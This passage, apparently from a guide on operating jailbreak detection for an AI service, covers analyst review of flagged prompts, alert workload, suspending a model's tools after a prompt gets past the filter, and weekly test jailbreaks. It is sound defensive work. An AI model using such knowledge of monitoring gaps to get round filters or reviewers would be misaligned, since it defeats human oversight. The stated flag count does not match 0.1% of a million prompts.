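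An operator could first show an analyst the suspicious segment, as Defender does, and require the analyst to record a reason before opening the full conversation. It could promptly delete conversations that turn out to be false alarms and keep confirmed attacks longer for retraining. It should keep the analyst's verdict with the record so that later readers don't mistake an unchecked flag for proof of an attack.

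Alerts help only if someone reads them. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the service in the opening example, with a million daily prompts, would produce nearly 2,000 flags a day. If each flag became an alert that took five minutes to check, the company would need about 20 analysts working eight hours a day. Grouping alerts by account and technique would reduce the work, but a company with two analysts would probably still leave many unread.

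The operator should therefore decide in advance what happens to an alert that nobody has opened. For instance, if a prompt got past the filter and the model then used a tool, the system could suspend that tool for the conversation until someone has reviewed the alert. The team could also send itself a test jailbreak every week, as in Microsoft's workshop, and measure how long a person takes to respond.
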